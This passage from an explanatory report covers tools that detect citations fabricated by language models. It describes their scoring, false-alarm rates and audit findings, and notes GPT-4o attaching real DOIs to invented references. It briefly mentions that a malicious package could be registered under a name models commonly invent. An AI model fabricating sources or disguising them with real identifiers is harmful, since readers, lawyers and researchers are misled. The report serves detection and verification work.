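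References are easier, because a system can check all of them against an index. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a public checker on the AtomGPT website. A language model splits the reference into fields, and the software searches the catalogue Semantic Scholar and scores the closest match from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

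A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial" and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". The researchers tested this scoring method on 100 invented references from papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. It labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified.

The partial matches show why searching for the title is not enough. Their titles averaged 94 in similarity to a real paper's, but their authors averaged only 8. A reference with a perfect title match, no matching authors and a half-matching journal scores 67.5. If the software can't find any authors or journal in the reference, it uses the title score in their place, so an invented reference with a real title could score 100.

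A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is real. In the test by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o often gave invented references the DOIs of real papers. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends checking the DOI, then the title and authors, then the record in several indexes, and sending any reference that fails to a person. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a web search before the final judgment.

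The AtomGPT test contained no genuine references, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five other checkers on 104 references from three documents. Of these references, 33 had problems such as a wrong DOI or a nonexistent source.

| Tool | Problems caught, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 | Flags that were right |
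|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

At best, about half of the flags were right, even though nearly a third of the references had problems. If only a tenth had problems, about one in six of RefChecker's flags would be right. The false alarms came from incomplete records, database gaps and software that misread the PDF. The test is small, but it suggests that a failed lookup is a reason to check a reference, not proof that a model invented it.

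Among tools that check citations, CheckIfExist labels a reference as verified, partial, mismatched or suspicious, HalluCiteChecker can highlight doubtful references in the PDF, and RefChecker reports errors and suggests corrections. All three leave the decision to a person. Organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them.

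Lookup can also work at a much larger scale. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who checked whether each reference's DOI or PubMed number matched the cited title. They found 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. But about 28 million of the 125.6 million references had no identifier to check.

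Checks on court cases and software packages need the same care. The invented citation for *Varghese* pointed to a real page, so a check has to compare the parties' names too. A package registry can confirm that a package with a given name exists, but not that it is the one the programmer needs. If someone registers a package under a name that models often invent, it will pass the check whatever it contains.

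### Real sources that do not support the claim

An existence check only confirms that a source has a catalogue record, so it would have passed the real precedents that *Varghese* cited for points they did not support. To check support, a system has to get the full text, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. The passage may be about a different group of people, describe a view in order to reject it, or report a weaker result than the one claimed.

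This comparison needs judgement, so a language model doing it can make mistakes of its own. The checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested compare titles, authors, years and identifiers instead, so a clean report from them means only that the works seem to exist.

### Trust in unflagged text

Flags may lead readers to trust every unflagged detail. In the 40-detail example, 3.6% of the unflagged details are still false. If the detector has an independent 70% chance of catching each of the four inventions, it catches all of them only 24% of the time. The errors it misses may also be more convincing, since probes do worst on false details that a model strongly associates with a well-known subject.

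Whether flags help depends on what the reader would have done without them. A reader with time to check ten of the 40 details at random would find one of the four invented ones on average, while a reader who checked the six or seven flagged details would find 2.8. But a reader who would otherwise have checked all 40, as a lawyer should before filing a brief, would find fewer errors by relying on the flags. None of these studies measured how readers treat unflagged text, so it isn't clear which case is more common.
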